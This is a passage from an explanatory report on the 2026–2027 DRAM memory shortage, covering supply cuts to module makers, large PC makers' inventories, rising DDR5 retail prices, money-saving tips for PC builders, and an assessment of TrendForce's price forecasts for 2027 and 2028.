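Samsung's 60–70% figure includes flash and refers to its medium- and long-term production plans, so it doesn't describe DRAM in 2027 specifically. It still leaves a fairly small part of the largest memory maker's output for everyone who buys by the quarter.

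### Why module makers lose the most

A module maker can't match a cloud company's offer because it has far less cash and its own customers, shops and smaller businesses, don't commit to purchases five years ahead. Team Group's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $311 million. The advance that Samsung was discussing with Microsoft would equal about eight years of sales at that rate.

In July, the chief executive of Apacer warned that the supply of DRAM chips to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). In September, Team Group said that module makers had recently received notices about their supply (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

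By late October, industry sources expected supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. That can't apply to all of the leading makers' DRAM, because Micron and TrendForce both expect the industry's output to grow by more than 20% in 2027. The sources probably meant deliveries to module makers or other small buyers.

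Module makers could lose 70% of their supply even in a growing industry, because they are small customers. There is no good public figure for their share of the world's DRAM bits, but if they buy 5%, a 70% cut would free 3.5% of world output, more than enough to cover the shortage that TrendForce estimated for 2026. A shift in supply that helps cloud companies modestly can therefore be disastrous for module makers. This arithmetic shows only that such a cut is possible, though, and Apacer's chief said only that it "could" happen.

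Micron also announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory and drives under its consumer brand, Crucial, to improve supply for its larger customers. Shipments to shops were to end in February 2026. People who used to buy Crucial modules now have to buy from module makers, which are getting fewer chips.

Even a contract doesn't guarantee a module maker enough memory. "We have contracts but can't get enough volume," Team Group's chief executive, Chen Ching-wen, said in November, according to TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026). Team Group buys the rest on the spot market, where it pays 30–50% more.

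TechSpot reports that the contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. At that price, the eight chips for a 16GB module would cost $384, and the premium would raise this to $499–576. These figures exclude the cost of the board and the module maker's profit.

Team Group has also moved away from PC owners. Consumers' share of its revenue fell from 75% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 35% in the same period of 2026, while the share from business customers, including makers of industrial equipment, rose from about 24% to 64%. Total revenue would have had to more than double to keep consumer revenue level. Because chip prices rose so much, even level revenue would probably have meant selling consumers far fewer modules.

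Chen, who expects worse, said the shortage would be most severe from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle of 2027, and that customers might find that "even money can't buy goods" (Lilly, 2026, *Apple And Team Group Reveal When The Memory Crisis Will Hit Peak*). Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* instead reports that the situation will worsen until the end of 2027. TechSpot also gives the middle of 2027, so that version is more likely.

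Lilly also reports that Team Group expects the prices of some products to rise by 30–40% a quarter in early 2027, several times the 5–10% that TrendForce expects for general-purpose DRAM in the first quarter. Chen may have meant the scarcest chips, but his forecast looks high given that sellers on the spot market were cutting prices in the same month. His complaint about the premium is easier to believe, because the spot price can fall and still be well above the contract price.

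Module makers stand to gain from these warnings, because they hold large stocks that become more valuable when prices rise, and because customers who expect a shortage buy sooner. Apacer had $383 million of memory in stock in July. If the value of that stock rose by 10%, Apacer would gain $38 million. Team Group's operating profit rose 46.8% in the third quarter and was about 44% of its revenue. That is a very high margin for a company that mostly puts other companies' chips on boards, and much of it probably comes from chips it bought when they were cheaper.

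Still, Apacer was raising another $124 million to secure supply. It would lose heavily on those purchases if prices collapsed, so its managers probably believed their own warning. The claim that module makers are getting fewer chips is more credible than any particular percentage, because it fits TrendForce's order of priority and what Micron did with Crucial.

### How large PC makers are placed

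The big PC makers bought memory early in 2026 to avoid later price increases, and some ordered more than they needed, according to TrendForce's November release on TechPowerUp. They also built computers early. TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026), published in September, forecast that about 53% of the year's notebooks would ship in the first half, although the second half is normally busier.

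The early shipments made the notebook market look stronger in 2026 than it was. In March, TrendForce's *Weakening Demand and Rising Supply Pressures Prompt Downward Revision* (2026) forecast that notebook shipments would fall 14.8% for the year. By September, the forecast decline had narrowed to 9.4%, partly because PC makers and their customers had bought earlier than they otherwise would have.

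Notebook shipments then fell 15.8% from the second quarter to the third, and TrendForce thought a further single-digit fall was possible in the fourth. Third-quarter notebook shipments were down 20.6% from a year earlier, to 46.4 million, and desktop shipments were down 23.5%, to 11.7 million, according to the research firm Omdia's figures in Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3*.

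Unsold computers are building up at PC makers and North American distributors. PC makers also hold more weeks' worth of DRAM than they did in the summer, and TrendForce expected those stocks to grow further in the fourth quarter. Some PC makers planned to change their memory purchases for that quarter and even the first quarter of 2027, and some had begun renegotiating which memory products they would take in 2027.

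These stocks would protect PC makers from a considerable cut in supply. Suppose they start 2027 with one month more memory than usual, put the same amount in each machine, and build 10.6% fewer machines, the drop TrendForce forecast for laptops in November. They could then buy about 18% less memory than in 2026 without running out. A module maker that loses 30–50% of its chips is much worse off.

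In the November release, TrendForce also says that memory makers tentatively plan to cut the supply of PC DRAM in 2027 because of AI demand. This is its clearest free-to-read statement that PC memory supply will fall. It makes 快科技's version of the October forecast more credible, although the release doesn't give the size of the cut and a tentative plan can change. A cut is still hard to reconcile with TrendForce's August figures, which left room for the supply of memory outside HBM and RDIMMs to grow by about 21%. The memory makers may have changed their plans in the autumn, when PC makers began asking for less.

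### Is the problem supply or cost?

Notebook makers were short of both processors and memory in 2026, but the processor shortage began to ease in the second quarter. That is probably part of why TrendForce, in its release of 8 October, named cost rather than supply as the main risk to notebooks in 2027. Evertiq's *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026) reports that, in the same release, TrendForce expected DRAM to stay tight and growth in PC DRAM supply to remain limited.

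In TrendForce's example of a typical notebook that sold for $900 in early 2025, the processor, DRAM and drive made up about 45% of the cost of parts. By the third quarter of 2026 they made up 68%. If the other parts cost the same as before, those three had become about 2.6 times as expensive, and the total cost of parts had risen by about 72%. TrendForce calculates that the brand would have to raise the notebook's price by about 80%, to roughly $1,620, to keep the same percentage margin.

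Most notebook prices hadn't yet risen that far, because brands still had components and machines from before the latest increases. As those run out, brands will have to charge more, earn less or build weaker machines. In October, TrendForce expected notebook shipments to fall slightly in 2027, but said the drop could reach a high single-digit percentage if component prices stayed high and brands passed on more of the cost. By November, its laptop forecast was even more pessimistic.

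A large PC maker with stocks and a supply agreement can probably get the memory it needs, but at a price that puts off some of its customers. Module makers are more likely to face a physical shortage.

Dell CEO Michael Dell told the Wall Street Journal in October that the memory shortage would worsen in 2027 and that he didn't expect substantial new capacity until 2029 or 2030, according to IT之家's *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026). TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* also reports his warning that the crisis could last until 2030.

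Michael Dell's warning is better evidence about servers than about PCs. His company had a record $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders, and a lack of memory was holding them up. The company signs long-term supply agreements, but IT之家 notes that it didn't say how far they cover consumer products. With that many server orders, Dell has a good reason to put servers first when memory is short.

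Lilly reported on 3 November that Apple raised concerns about the rising cost of memory on its latest earnings call. Apple can pay more than almost any other PC maker, so its concern suggests that smaller brands will find 2027 harder.

### Shouldn't falling PC sales make memory cheaper?

Memory prices usually fall when PC sales do, as they did in 2022. In 2026 the contract price of PC DRAM kept rising even as PC sales fell, because memory makers could sell their factories' output to other customers. TrendForce says they are under relatively little pressure to find buyers for the capacity they use for PC memory. If a PC maker refuses a price, the memory maker can make more server memory instead. PC memory is therefore unlikely to get much cheaper while server companies will pay as much for memory made from the same wafers.

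PCs also use too little of the world's DRAM for weak sales to end the shortage. If they use 15% of it, a 10.6% drop in PC numbers frees about 1.6% of world supply. That is about the size of the 2026 shortage, but TrendForce expects a larger one in 2027, and its forecast presumably already accounts for weak PC sales.

PC makers have also been able to cope with the higher prices. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) of the research firm IDC found in July that the industry's revenue was growing while its shipments fell, because companies were raising prices faster than demand was dropping. A PC maker in that position has less reason to refuse expensive memory. The autumn's unsold stock suggests that this can't last long.

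TrendForce expected PC DRAM prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter than in the third, partly because demand was weak. It said the memory makers could afford to moderate their increases a little. They want to keep their PC customers, whom they expect to need more memory later for AI programs that run on the PC itself.

The effect was much bigger for PC drives. TrendForce expected their contract prices to rise by less than 5% in the fourth quarter, compared with 15–20% for flash memory in general. PC makers bought only what they needed and refused larger increases, which they could do because Chinese suppliers and module makers were offering smaller increases. They have fewer alternatives for DRAM. The obvious one is CXMT, but US law makes its chips harder for some PC makers to use.

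Falling PC sales would bring DRAM prices down only if demand from servers weakened too. Long-term agreements would give memory makers some protection, but perhaps less than their terms suggest. Kim and Song recall that big technology companies rushed to sign such agreements in 2017 and 2018, then delayed their purchases when they had too much stock, and prices fell sharply in 2019. In 2012 the chip company AMD had promised to buy more wafers than it could use, and its supplier GlobalFoundries let it out of part of the deal for $320 million. Samsung would probably also rather renegotiate with Microsoft than lose it as a customer.

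The agreements could make a fall in PC memory prices steeper. In the earlier example, the makers had 100 units and had promised 75. If total demand drops to 95 and the customers with agreements still take their 75, the others want only 20 of the remaining 25 units. The surplus of 5 units is about 5% of total demand but 25% of demand from buyers without agreements. Kim and Song point out that the makers couldn't easily cut production, because they would have to make the promised volumes first. The makers might also move spare AI capacity into ordinary memory, they note. Module makers would then have plenty of chips to choose from, but they would lose money on the expensive stock they had built up.

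## What does the shortage mean for people who build or upgrade a PC?

People who build their own PCs mostly buy memory from module makers, who come last when chipmakers allocate their supply. In the United States, the cheapest 32 GB DDR5 kits cost just under $500 in late November 2026. In August 2025, Crucial sold one for $77.99, according to PC Gamer's *Tech price rises*.

### What does a 32 GB kit cost?

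Price trackers measure different things, so their figures for the same month can differ by almost $200. Some follow one product, some list the cheapest kit in any shop, and some average all the kits on sale. MemRadar's *G.Skill Trident Z5 RGB 32GB* tracks a fast kit with built-in lights, using Amazon prices from the data company Keepa. The table compares its monthly averages with the lowest prices that technology sites found for 32 GB kits.

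| Month | G.Skill kit, average on Amazon | Cheapest 32 GB kit found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | $130 | – |
| October 2025 | $174 | – |
| December 2025 | $499 | – |
| January 2026 | $475 | $350 |
| March 2026 | $523 | – |
| June 2026 | $475 | $375 |
| September 2026 | $550 | $389 |
| October 2026 | $580 | $450 |
| November 2026 | – | $488 |

The prices in the last column come from Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026) for January and *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum* (2026) for June, Stockton's *This $389 32GB DDR5 RAM kit is the cheapest on sale* (2026) for September, Warwick's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450* (2026) for October, and BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026) for November. The October and November prices are for DDR5-6000, a popular speed, so a slower kit may have been a little cheaper.

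The G.Skill kit nearly tripled in price between October and December 2025 but rose only about 10% over the next nine months. The cheapest kits rose 39% from January to November 2026, so their prices have been catching up with those of better-known kits. The G.Skill average for October 2026 covers only the first five days, including one at $713, and the other four days averaged about $547.

A Corsair kit averaged $600 in November and cost $570 on 5 December, according to MemRadar's *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History*.

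Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*, gives a much higher figure, an average of about $675 in late November. It probably comes from PCPartPicker, which publishes average prices by generation, size and speed across several large US shops (SlashGear, *Are Ram Prices Slowing Down?*). An average includes expensive kits that few people buy, so the $675 can be correct even though Clark (2026), in *DDR5 RAM prices are brutal right now*, found six kits under $500 that same week. By June, Tom's Hardware considered averages almost useless because prices varied so much.

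The best measure of the change over a year is probably MemRadar's (2026) index, which compares the same products at both dates. On 27 September 2026 the typical DDR5 kit cost 361% more than a year earlier, or 4.6 times as much. In MemRadar's October record, the increase was 323% across 61 kits (Malcolm, *MemRadar*). Prices had started to climb in October 2025, so the October comparison starts from a higher price, and the smaller figure doesn't mean that memory got cheaper.

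Larger kits no longer cost less per gigabyte. BottleneckPC's November prices were $248 for 16 GB and $1,000 for 64 GB, or $15–16 per gigabyte for either size. Some 64 GB kits cost more. One from Crucial rose from a typical $184 in 2025 to $1,245 in late October 2026, according to MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*.

DDR4 prices have risen less. In Tom's Hardware's tracker, 32 GB cost $60–90 in October 2025 and $150–180 in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's later article *Grab 32 GB of RAM for just $209.99* treats that price as a rare bargain. In MemRadar's index, DDR4 rose 119% over the year to September but fell 7.8% in the last six months of that period. In November, BottleneckPC's 16 GB DDR4 kit cost $130, about half the price of the same amount of DDR5.

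European prices followed a similar path. TweakTown's *Some good news, DDR5 memory pricing is actually dropping in Europe* (2026) puts the average 32 GB DDR5 kit at around €100 in October 2025. In Germany, a Kingston kit cost about €550 in early January and €463 a few weeks later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Retail DDR5 memory prices slowly drop in Europe* (2026), though TweakTown says it was a Corsair kit. By August, German prices had reached a new record, with one 64 GB kit at €1,093, according to Max's *DDR5 RAM Prices Hit New Record In August 2026* (2026), which cites the German site 3DCenter. These prices include sales tax, about 16% of the total in Germany, while US prices don't.

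### How much more does a whole PC cost?

The example below is a modest gaming PC that cost $1,000 in early autumn 2025. The memory prices are close to the cheapest available. The 1 TB drive is assumed to cost $70 in 2025, and its later price adds MemRadar's 131% increase for fast drives. The other parts (processor, graphics card, motherboard, case and power supply) are assumed to cost the same in both years, so that only memory and storage change the total.

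| | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 GB of DDR5 | $100 | $488 |
| 1 TB drive | $70 | $162 |
| Everything else | $830 | $830 |
| **Total** | **$1,000** | **$1,480** |
| Memory's share | 10% | 33% |

The PC costs 48% more, and memory accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. With the G.Skill kit instead, memory's share of the PC's price rises from 13% to about 36%. A more expensive graphics card would raise the total but lower memory's share. If the price of a $350 card rose by 20%, the PC would cost $1,550 and memory would make up 31% of that.

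Choosing 16 GB would lower the November total to $1,240. With 64 GB it would be $1,992, and the memory would cost slightly more than all the other parts together. Wang (2026) found in *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out Your PC's RAM* that, for the largest capacities, a new computer can be cheaper than filling an old one with memory. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* lists 128 GB at $3,399, more than the price of two of these PCs.

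### What is the "RAMpocalypse"?

"RAMpocalypse" combines "apocalypse" with RAM (random-access memory), the everyday name for a PC's DRAM. Nobody seems to know who coined it. Law360 used it in a headline in June 2026, and by October *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (Hale, 2026) used it without explanation. Variants include "RAM apocalypse", in *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (Warwick, 2026), and "RAMageddon", in *RAMageddon* (Hermes, 2026). Hermes writes that a stick of RAM now costs more than the rest of the machine, but in the example above that is true only of a PC with 64 GB.

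According to MemRadar's index, drives cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. Hale reports that PC shipments fell by about a fifth. The processor shortage and early buying also contributed to that drop.

People also seem to be using less memory. Liu (2026), in *PC's with 64GB of RAM plummet 18% as memory prices soar*, reports that the proportion of PCs with 64 GB fell by 18% in a year, based on data from CPU-Z, a free program that identifies the parts in a PC. The 18% is apparently a relative drop (from 10% to 8.2%, for example). Liu calls this the first recorded drop in PC memory capacity. Udinmwen (2026), in *Is DDR4 back?*, describes a surge in DDR4 use, which he attributes to high memory prices holding back DDR5.

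CPU-Z data cover only people who run CPU-Z, and that group changes from year to year. Few owners take memory out of a working PC, so an 18% fall probably means that new PCs have less memory or that owners are selling spare modules. It could also mean that more people with old PCs are running CPU-Z before deciding whether to upgrade, which may also explain DDR4's comeback.

The evidence that shops are running out of memory is more anecdotal. Tom's Hardware's tracker listed several kits as out of stock in January and described scalpers and bots buying up the best deals within seconds. PC Gamer tracked one Crucial kit that became scarce in late November 2025 and sold out in December, but Micron was closing the Crucial brand at the time. In June 2026, however, a Tom's Hardware reader described a Micro Center shop with shelves "overflowing" with memory, drives and graphics cards. A shop can have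 plenty of memory during a shortage if few customers will pay the price.

Another reader had given up plans to replace a DDR4 machine with a DDR5 one. There must be many such cancelled builds, but nobody counts them. Reports about graphics cards also need care. The site that published Pritchard's article carries a story about Intel's Arc B580, which launched at $249, selling for $600 on Newegg, but according to the headline, Newegg wasn't the seller. Theft and fraud are obvious risks with a $500 part that fits in a pocket, but there seem to be no figures for either.

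### Why don't shop prices follow contract prices?

In spring 2026, shop prices fell while memory makers were charging more. The average price of the G.Skill kit fell 10%, from $523 in March to $472 in May. Over the same two months, the contract price of the 8Gb DDR4 chip rose from $13 to $20. In Germany, the prices of 20 DDR5 products fell by an average of 7.2% in March, according to 3DCenter figures cited in OrdinaryTech's *Why RAM Prices Are Dropping in 2026* (2026).

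The British technology site Club386 had just published an optimistic article about these price cuts when it spoke to Ben Miles, a consultant for the memory distributor M2M. Miles saw "no green shoots" in the price of DRAM and thought resellers were cutting prices to turn their stock into cash.

A shop with older stock that it bought cheaply can lower its price and still make a profit, even if replacing the stock would cost more. TechRadar's *Good news RAM prices seem to have finally stabilized* reports that customers had begun to give up by January, when average prices on PCPartPicker levelled off just as TrendForce was forecasting a 55–60% rise in contract prices. In July, *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) again described buyers who couldn't pay any more.

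The spring discounts didn't last. TechRadar's *DDR5 RAM hits painful new high in pricing* reports that the cheapest 32 GB kits had gone up 20% in two months, to $360, which implies a low of around $300. Their price then rose another 25% between early September and mid-November, although contract prices were climbing more slowly by then.

Shop prices could keep rising in 2027 even if contract prices stop. TechSpot reported a September contract price of $48 per 16Gb chip. At that price, the chips in a 32 GB kit would cost $768, more than the $488 BottleneckPC found for a finished kit. Most module makers may pay less than $48, but even at $1.90 per gigabit, Counterpoint's average for all DRAM, the chips would cost $486. That would leave $2 of the kit's price for the circuit board, the module maker and the shop.

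So the cheapest kits probably contain chips that module makers bought before the latest increases. As those chips run out, sellers will have to raise prices or stop selling the cheapest kits. The gap looks even bigger for DDR4. At October's contract price of $27.50 for each 8Gb chip, the chips for 32 GB would cost $880, about four times the $210 sale price. A gap that large suggests that the contract price of this old chip is a poor guide to what DDR4 module makers pay. Still, kit prices could jump if cheap DDR4 stock runs out.

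Shop prices can also fall before contract prices do. Sellers who expect memory to get cheaper will want to sell their stock first, and module makers hold large stocks that they could sell quickly. The falling spot prices of November 2026 may be an early sign of this. The Corsair kit's price fell 10% in the 30 days to 5 December, but it had also briefly been $749 earlier that month, so one kit's price is weak evidence.

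### Is it better to buy now or wait?

TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 8–31% over 2027. If the price of a $488 kit rises at the same rate, the kit will cost between $527 and $639 at the end of the year. A buyer who needs the memory during 2027 would therefore save roughly $40–150 by buying now, and perhaps more if shops also raise their prices to catch up with the cost of chips.

The possible loss from buying now is larger but less likely. If AI spending collapsed and the kit went back to $100, an early buyer would have paid $388 too much. Few people in the industry expect that soon. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected AI hardware to remain scarce for another two or three years, according to TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever, with DDR4 up 24%*. TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'* reports that the brokerage KB Securities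 predicted a severe shortage in 2027.

Buying now makes sense for someone who has no working PC or too little memory for their job. Someone whose PC still does what they need has a good reason to wait until 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to fall. The worst option is to buy memory now for a PC that won't be built until 2028, because the buyer pays close to the peak price for memory they can't use until then.

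It's worth waiting a few days to avoid a bad price. The G.Skill kit reached $712.99 on 4 October and cost $163 less the next day. Waiting for a sale is less useful. BottleneckPC checked its recommended kits just before Amazon's Black Friday week and found them within a few dollars of their earlier prices. BottleneckPC earns commission when readers buy, so it has an interest in telling them not to wait, but its price checks support the advice. In early October, MemRadar suggested that buyers consider waiting to buy the G.Skill kit because its price was 2% above its 90-day average. That average reflects only past prices, and similar kits got more expensive afterwards.

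### How can a buyer spend less?

**Builders can save money by buying less memory or slower memory.** A 16 GB kit costs $240 less than a 32 GB kit and is enough for many games. But when a PC runs out of memory, it moves data to its far slower drive, and games can stutter badly. Buying a slower 32 GB kit is safer but saves less. Tom's Hardware's *Corsair's Vengeance 32GB DDR5-5200 RAM becomes the cheapest 2x16GB kit* lists one for $379.

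**Fit one module instead of two.** Club386's *Yikes, 64GB DDR5 memory kits now cost as much as a PlayStation* points out that one 16 GB module usually costs less than two 8 GB modules. It also leaves a slot free for another later. The drawback is speed, because an ordinary desktop processor can read from two modules at once. The peak data rate is the number of transfers per second, times eight bytes, times the number of modules working in parallel:

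| Memory | Peak data rate |
| --- | --- |
| Two DDR5-6000 modules | 96 GB per second |
| Two DDR5-5200 modules | 83 GB per second |
| Two DDR4-3200 modules | 51 GB per second |
| One DDR5-6000 module | 48 GB per second |

In most games the graphics card limits the frame rate, so halving the memory's data rate lowers the frame rate by less than half. Club386 expects the loss to be smaller than from choosing a slower graphics card, and advises spending the money on the card. That is reasonable for a PC with a separate graphics card, but a PC that relies on graphics built into the processor will lose much more performance, because those graphics use the PC's main memory.

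**Adding memory to a DDR4 system** avoids the need for a new motherboard and usually a new processor. The table shows that a pair of ordinary DDR4 modules has about the same peak data rate as one DDR5 module. Wood (2026), in *Why RAM and SSD Prices Tripled in 2026 (and What to Do)*, calls DDR4 an "escape hatch", but OrdinaryTech, which sells PCs, says it is now less effective as one because DDR4 prices have also more than doubled.

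Building a new DDR4 machine is harder to justify. In January, Tom's Hardware thought it made little sense because suitable processors and motherboards were hard to get. The case for building one improved in June, when AMD announced the return of the Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a fast gaming processor that works with DDR4 boards and depends less on memory speed because it has a large built-in cache. Intel also hinted that it would keep selling older processors that work with DDR4. But anyone who builds a DDR4 PC will have to replace the memory, motherboard and processor together at the next big upgrade.

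Tom's Hardware recommends buying memory used or in a bundle. Used modules may have no warranty, and a faulty one can cause crashes that are hard to trace, so a buyer should run a memory test while the modules can still be returned. Shops that bundle memory with a processor or motherboard sell the memory below its usual price. A bundle helps only if the buyer wants the other part and wouldn't have found it cheaper elsewhere.

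One option is to buy a finished PC. The unsold computers that PC makers and distributors held in autumn 2026 may be some of the best bargains left, because many were made before the latest cost increases, but they won't last long. It's worth checking how much memory a PC has, whether it is one module or two, and whether the motherboard has free memory slots.

**One option is a notebook with replaceable memory.** The buyer of a notebook with soldered LPDDR pays 2026 prices for all the memory the machine will ever have. A notebook with sockets can start with 16 GB and get more when prices fall. Framework, a US company that makes repairable notebooks, sells some models without memory, so customers can reuse modules from an older machine or shop around. Notebooks with sockets tend to be thicker, and LPDDR is usually faster and uses less power. For someone who would otherwise pay for 32 GB just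 in case, sockets are probably worth these drawbacks.

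## How far can the forecast for 2027 be trusted?

In late 2025 and 2026, TrendForce correctly forecast that memory prices would rise but repeatedly underestimated the increase. Its forecast for 2027 could still be too high, because TrendForce might be just as slow to notice the end of the boom.

### TrendForce's record

TrendForce publishes an expected range for contract prices around the start of each quarter, and sometimes revises it while makers and buyers are still negotiating. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13%. On 29 October it raised the forecast to 18–23% because cloud companies were ordering more, and said it would probably have to raise it again. Prices actually rose 45–50%, according to TrendForce figures carried by I-Connect007, an electronics trade site. A buyer who had budgeted for the midpoint of the first range paid about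 a third more than planned, and one who had budgeted for the midpoint of the revised range paid 22% more.

The next quarter began the same way, with TrendForce raising its forecast for the price increase from 55–60% to 90–95%, according to its price service DRAMeXchange. PC sales in late 2025 had been stronger than it expected, which left PC makers widely short of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), released on 2 February, forecast that PC DRAM prices would at least double.

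Revenue provides a rough check on the revised forecast. TrendForce's latest estimates imply DRAM revenue of about $682 billion for 2026. Subtracting the second and third quarters, and a fourth quarter in line with its price forecast, leaves roughly $95–115 billion for the first quarter, about twice the previous quarter's $53.6 billion. TrendForce expected shipments to be nearly flat, so most of the doubling must have come from prices, and the revised forecast was about right.

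| Quarter | First forecast | Revised forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | Close to the revised forecast, judging by revenue |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | – | 13–18% by TrendForce's estimate, but revenue suggests more |

The forecast for the third quarter of 2026 comes from TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), and TrendForce still gave the same range at the end of September. But industry revenue rose 24.5% that quarter while shipments rose only about 4% by Counterpoint's count, so the average price per bit rose about 20%. TrendForce's estimate for all DRAM, including HBM, was 8–13%. The average price also rises when makers sell more of their expensive products, which may explain part of the gap. Still, TrendForce's estimate again looks low.

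In October, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gave much higher figures, with contract prices rising about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. TrendForce was relaying press reports, not its own survey results. The 40% is probably too high as an average, because revenue grew by only 24.5%, so shipments would have had to fall by 11%.

TrendForce has also raised its estimates for the whole memory market (DRAM and flash together). In May 2026, it raised its 2026 estimate by 61% and its 2027 estimate by 52%, mainly because of AI agents. The November estimates are higher still.

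| Forecast | Before May 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All memory, 2026 | $551.6 billion | $889.3 billion | About $1.01 trillion |
| All memory, 2027 | $842.7 billion | $1.28 trillion | $1.57 trillion |
| DRAM only, 2026 | – | $618.7 billion | About $682 billion |
| DRAM only, 2027 | – | $903.3 billion | $1.153 trillion |

(The November figures for 2026 are calculated from TrendForce's growth rates for 2027.)

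Most of these errors came from underestimating demand, such as the growth in server shipments in 2026. Supply a year ahead is easier to forecast because factories take years to build.

All of these misses come from one boom and have much the same cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five or six. That makes them limited evidence that prices in 2027 will also rise more than TrendForce expects. A forecaster who relies heavily on recent conditions will guess too low while demand is speeding up and too high once it slows.

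TrendForce may already have overestimated how long the flash memory shortage would last. In July it expected supply to loosen in the second half of 2027. By November it expected flash contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, after forecasting a rise of 15–20% for the quarter before. If its DRAM forecast is too late by a similar amount, DRAM prices could start falling in the middle of 2027.

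### What did TrendForce expect in November?

At its event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce gave a range for conventional DRAM prices in each quarter of 2027, which EconoTimes reported. Each increase applies to the price after the previous one, so the ranges have to be multiplied together:

lowest: 1.05 × 1.03 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.08

highest: 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.31

The table sets the price in the last quarter of 2026 at 100.

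| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast increase | Price at the low end | Price at the midpoint | Price at the high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5–10% | 105 | 108 | 110 |
| Second | 3–8% | 108 | 113 | 119 |
| Third | 0–5% | 108 | 116 | 125 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 108 | 119 | 131 |

Prices therefore end 2027 about 8–31% higher than they end 2026, and most of the increase comes in the first half.

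Prices could plausibly end up outside this range. Its highest price is 21% above its lowest, but in the fourth quarter of 2025 TrendForce's first forecast was off by about 33% in a single quarter. A miss of that size from the midpoint would leave prices at the end of 2027 either 11% lower or 59% higher than a year earlier. A miss that large is less likely when prices are changing more slowly, but a PC maker shouldn't treat a 31% increase as the worst case.

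A week later, TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for both DRAM and flash memory, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) gives the new DRAM figure as $1.153 trillion, up 69% on 2026. That is still 28% above the May forecast, so TrendForce must have raised its forecast at least once in between, and the latest cut reversed only part of the increase.

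The 69% is growth in annual revenue, not in the price of memory. Prices rose so much during 2026 that revenue was far higher at the end of the year than at the start. If DRAM revenue grows by 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, in line with TrendForce's price forecast, and then stays at that level, revenue in 2027 will still be 30–35% higher than in 2026. Only the rest of the 69% has to come from larger shipments and further price increases.

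Smaller orders from some Chinese cloud companies led to the cut. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that these companies reduced their 2027 orders for server DRAM outside their long-term agreements, and that North American cloud companies quickly took the supply they gave up. TrendForce therefore still expected DRAM to be scarce throughout 2027. It expected price increases to shrink each quarter and possibly stop in the second half.

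Chinese companies also cut their orders for server drives, partly because they couldn't get enough AI processors to go with them. This time the extra North American orders weren't large enough to make up for the cuts. Flash makers are also expanding output by 25–30% in 2027, so TrendForce expected a flash surplus. The comparison is good evidence that DRAM was scarcer than flash in late 2026, since another buyer was waiting for each cancelled DRAM order. It also means the DRAM forecast now depends more on a few North American companies.

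On 27 November, TrendForce published two scenarios for DRAM. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that buyers had been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter, and that DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly as a result. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) gives their reasons in more detail:

- The result of the US midterm elections could affect how quickly companies build data centres.
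- Nvidia might change how it helps to finance "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors.
- New US export rules restrict advanced AI chips for data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip factories also need US permission to supply certain advanced chips to Chinese designers.

In the base scenario, price increases get smaller during 2027, prices may be flat in the second half, and contract prices for all types of DRAM fall from the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce expects makers to keep increasing supply strongly through 2028 and server shipments to grow more slowly that year.

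In the scenario that is pessimistic for memory makers, server companies cut their purchases further and companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks. Neoclouds invest less or merge, and the US tightens its export rules again. Conventional DRAM prices then start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

Even that scenario wouldn't make memory cheap by the end of 2027. If prices followed the low end of TrendForce's ranges for three quarters and then fell 10% in the fourth, they would end the year only 3% lower than they started it. TrendForce didn't publish a scenario in which prices rise faster than expected, although until then prices had risen faster than it forecast.

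### Will prices really stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028?

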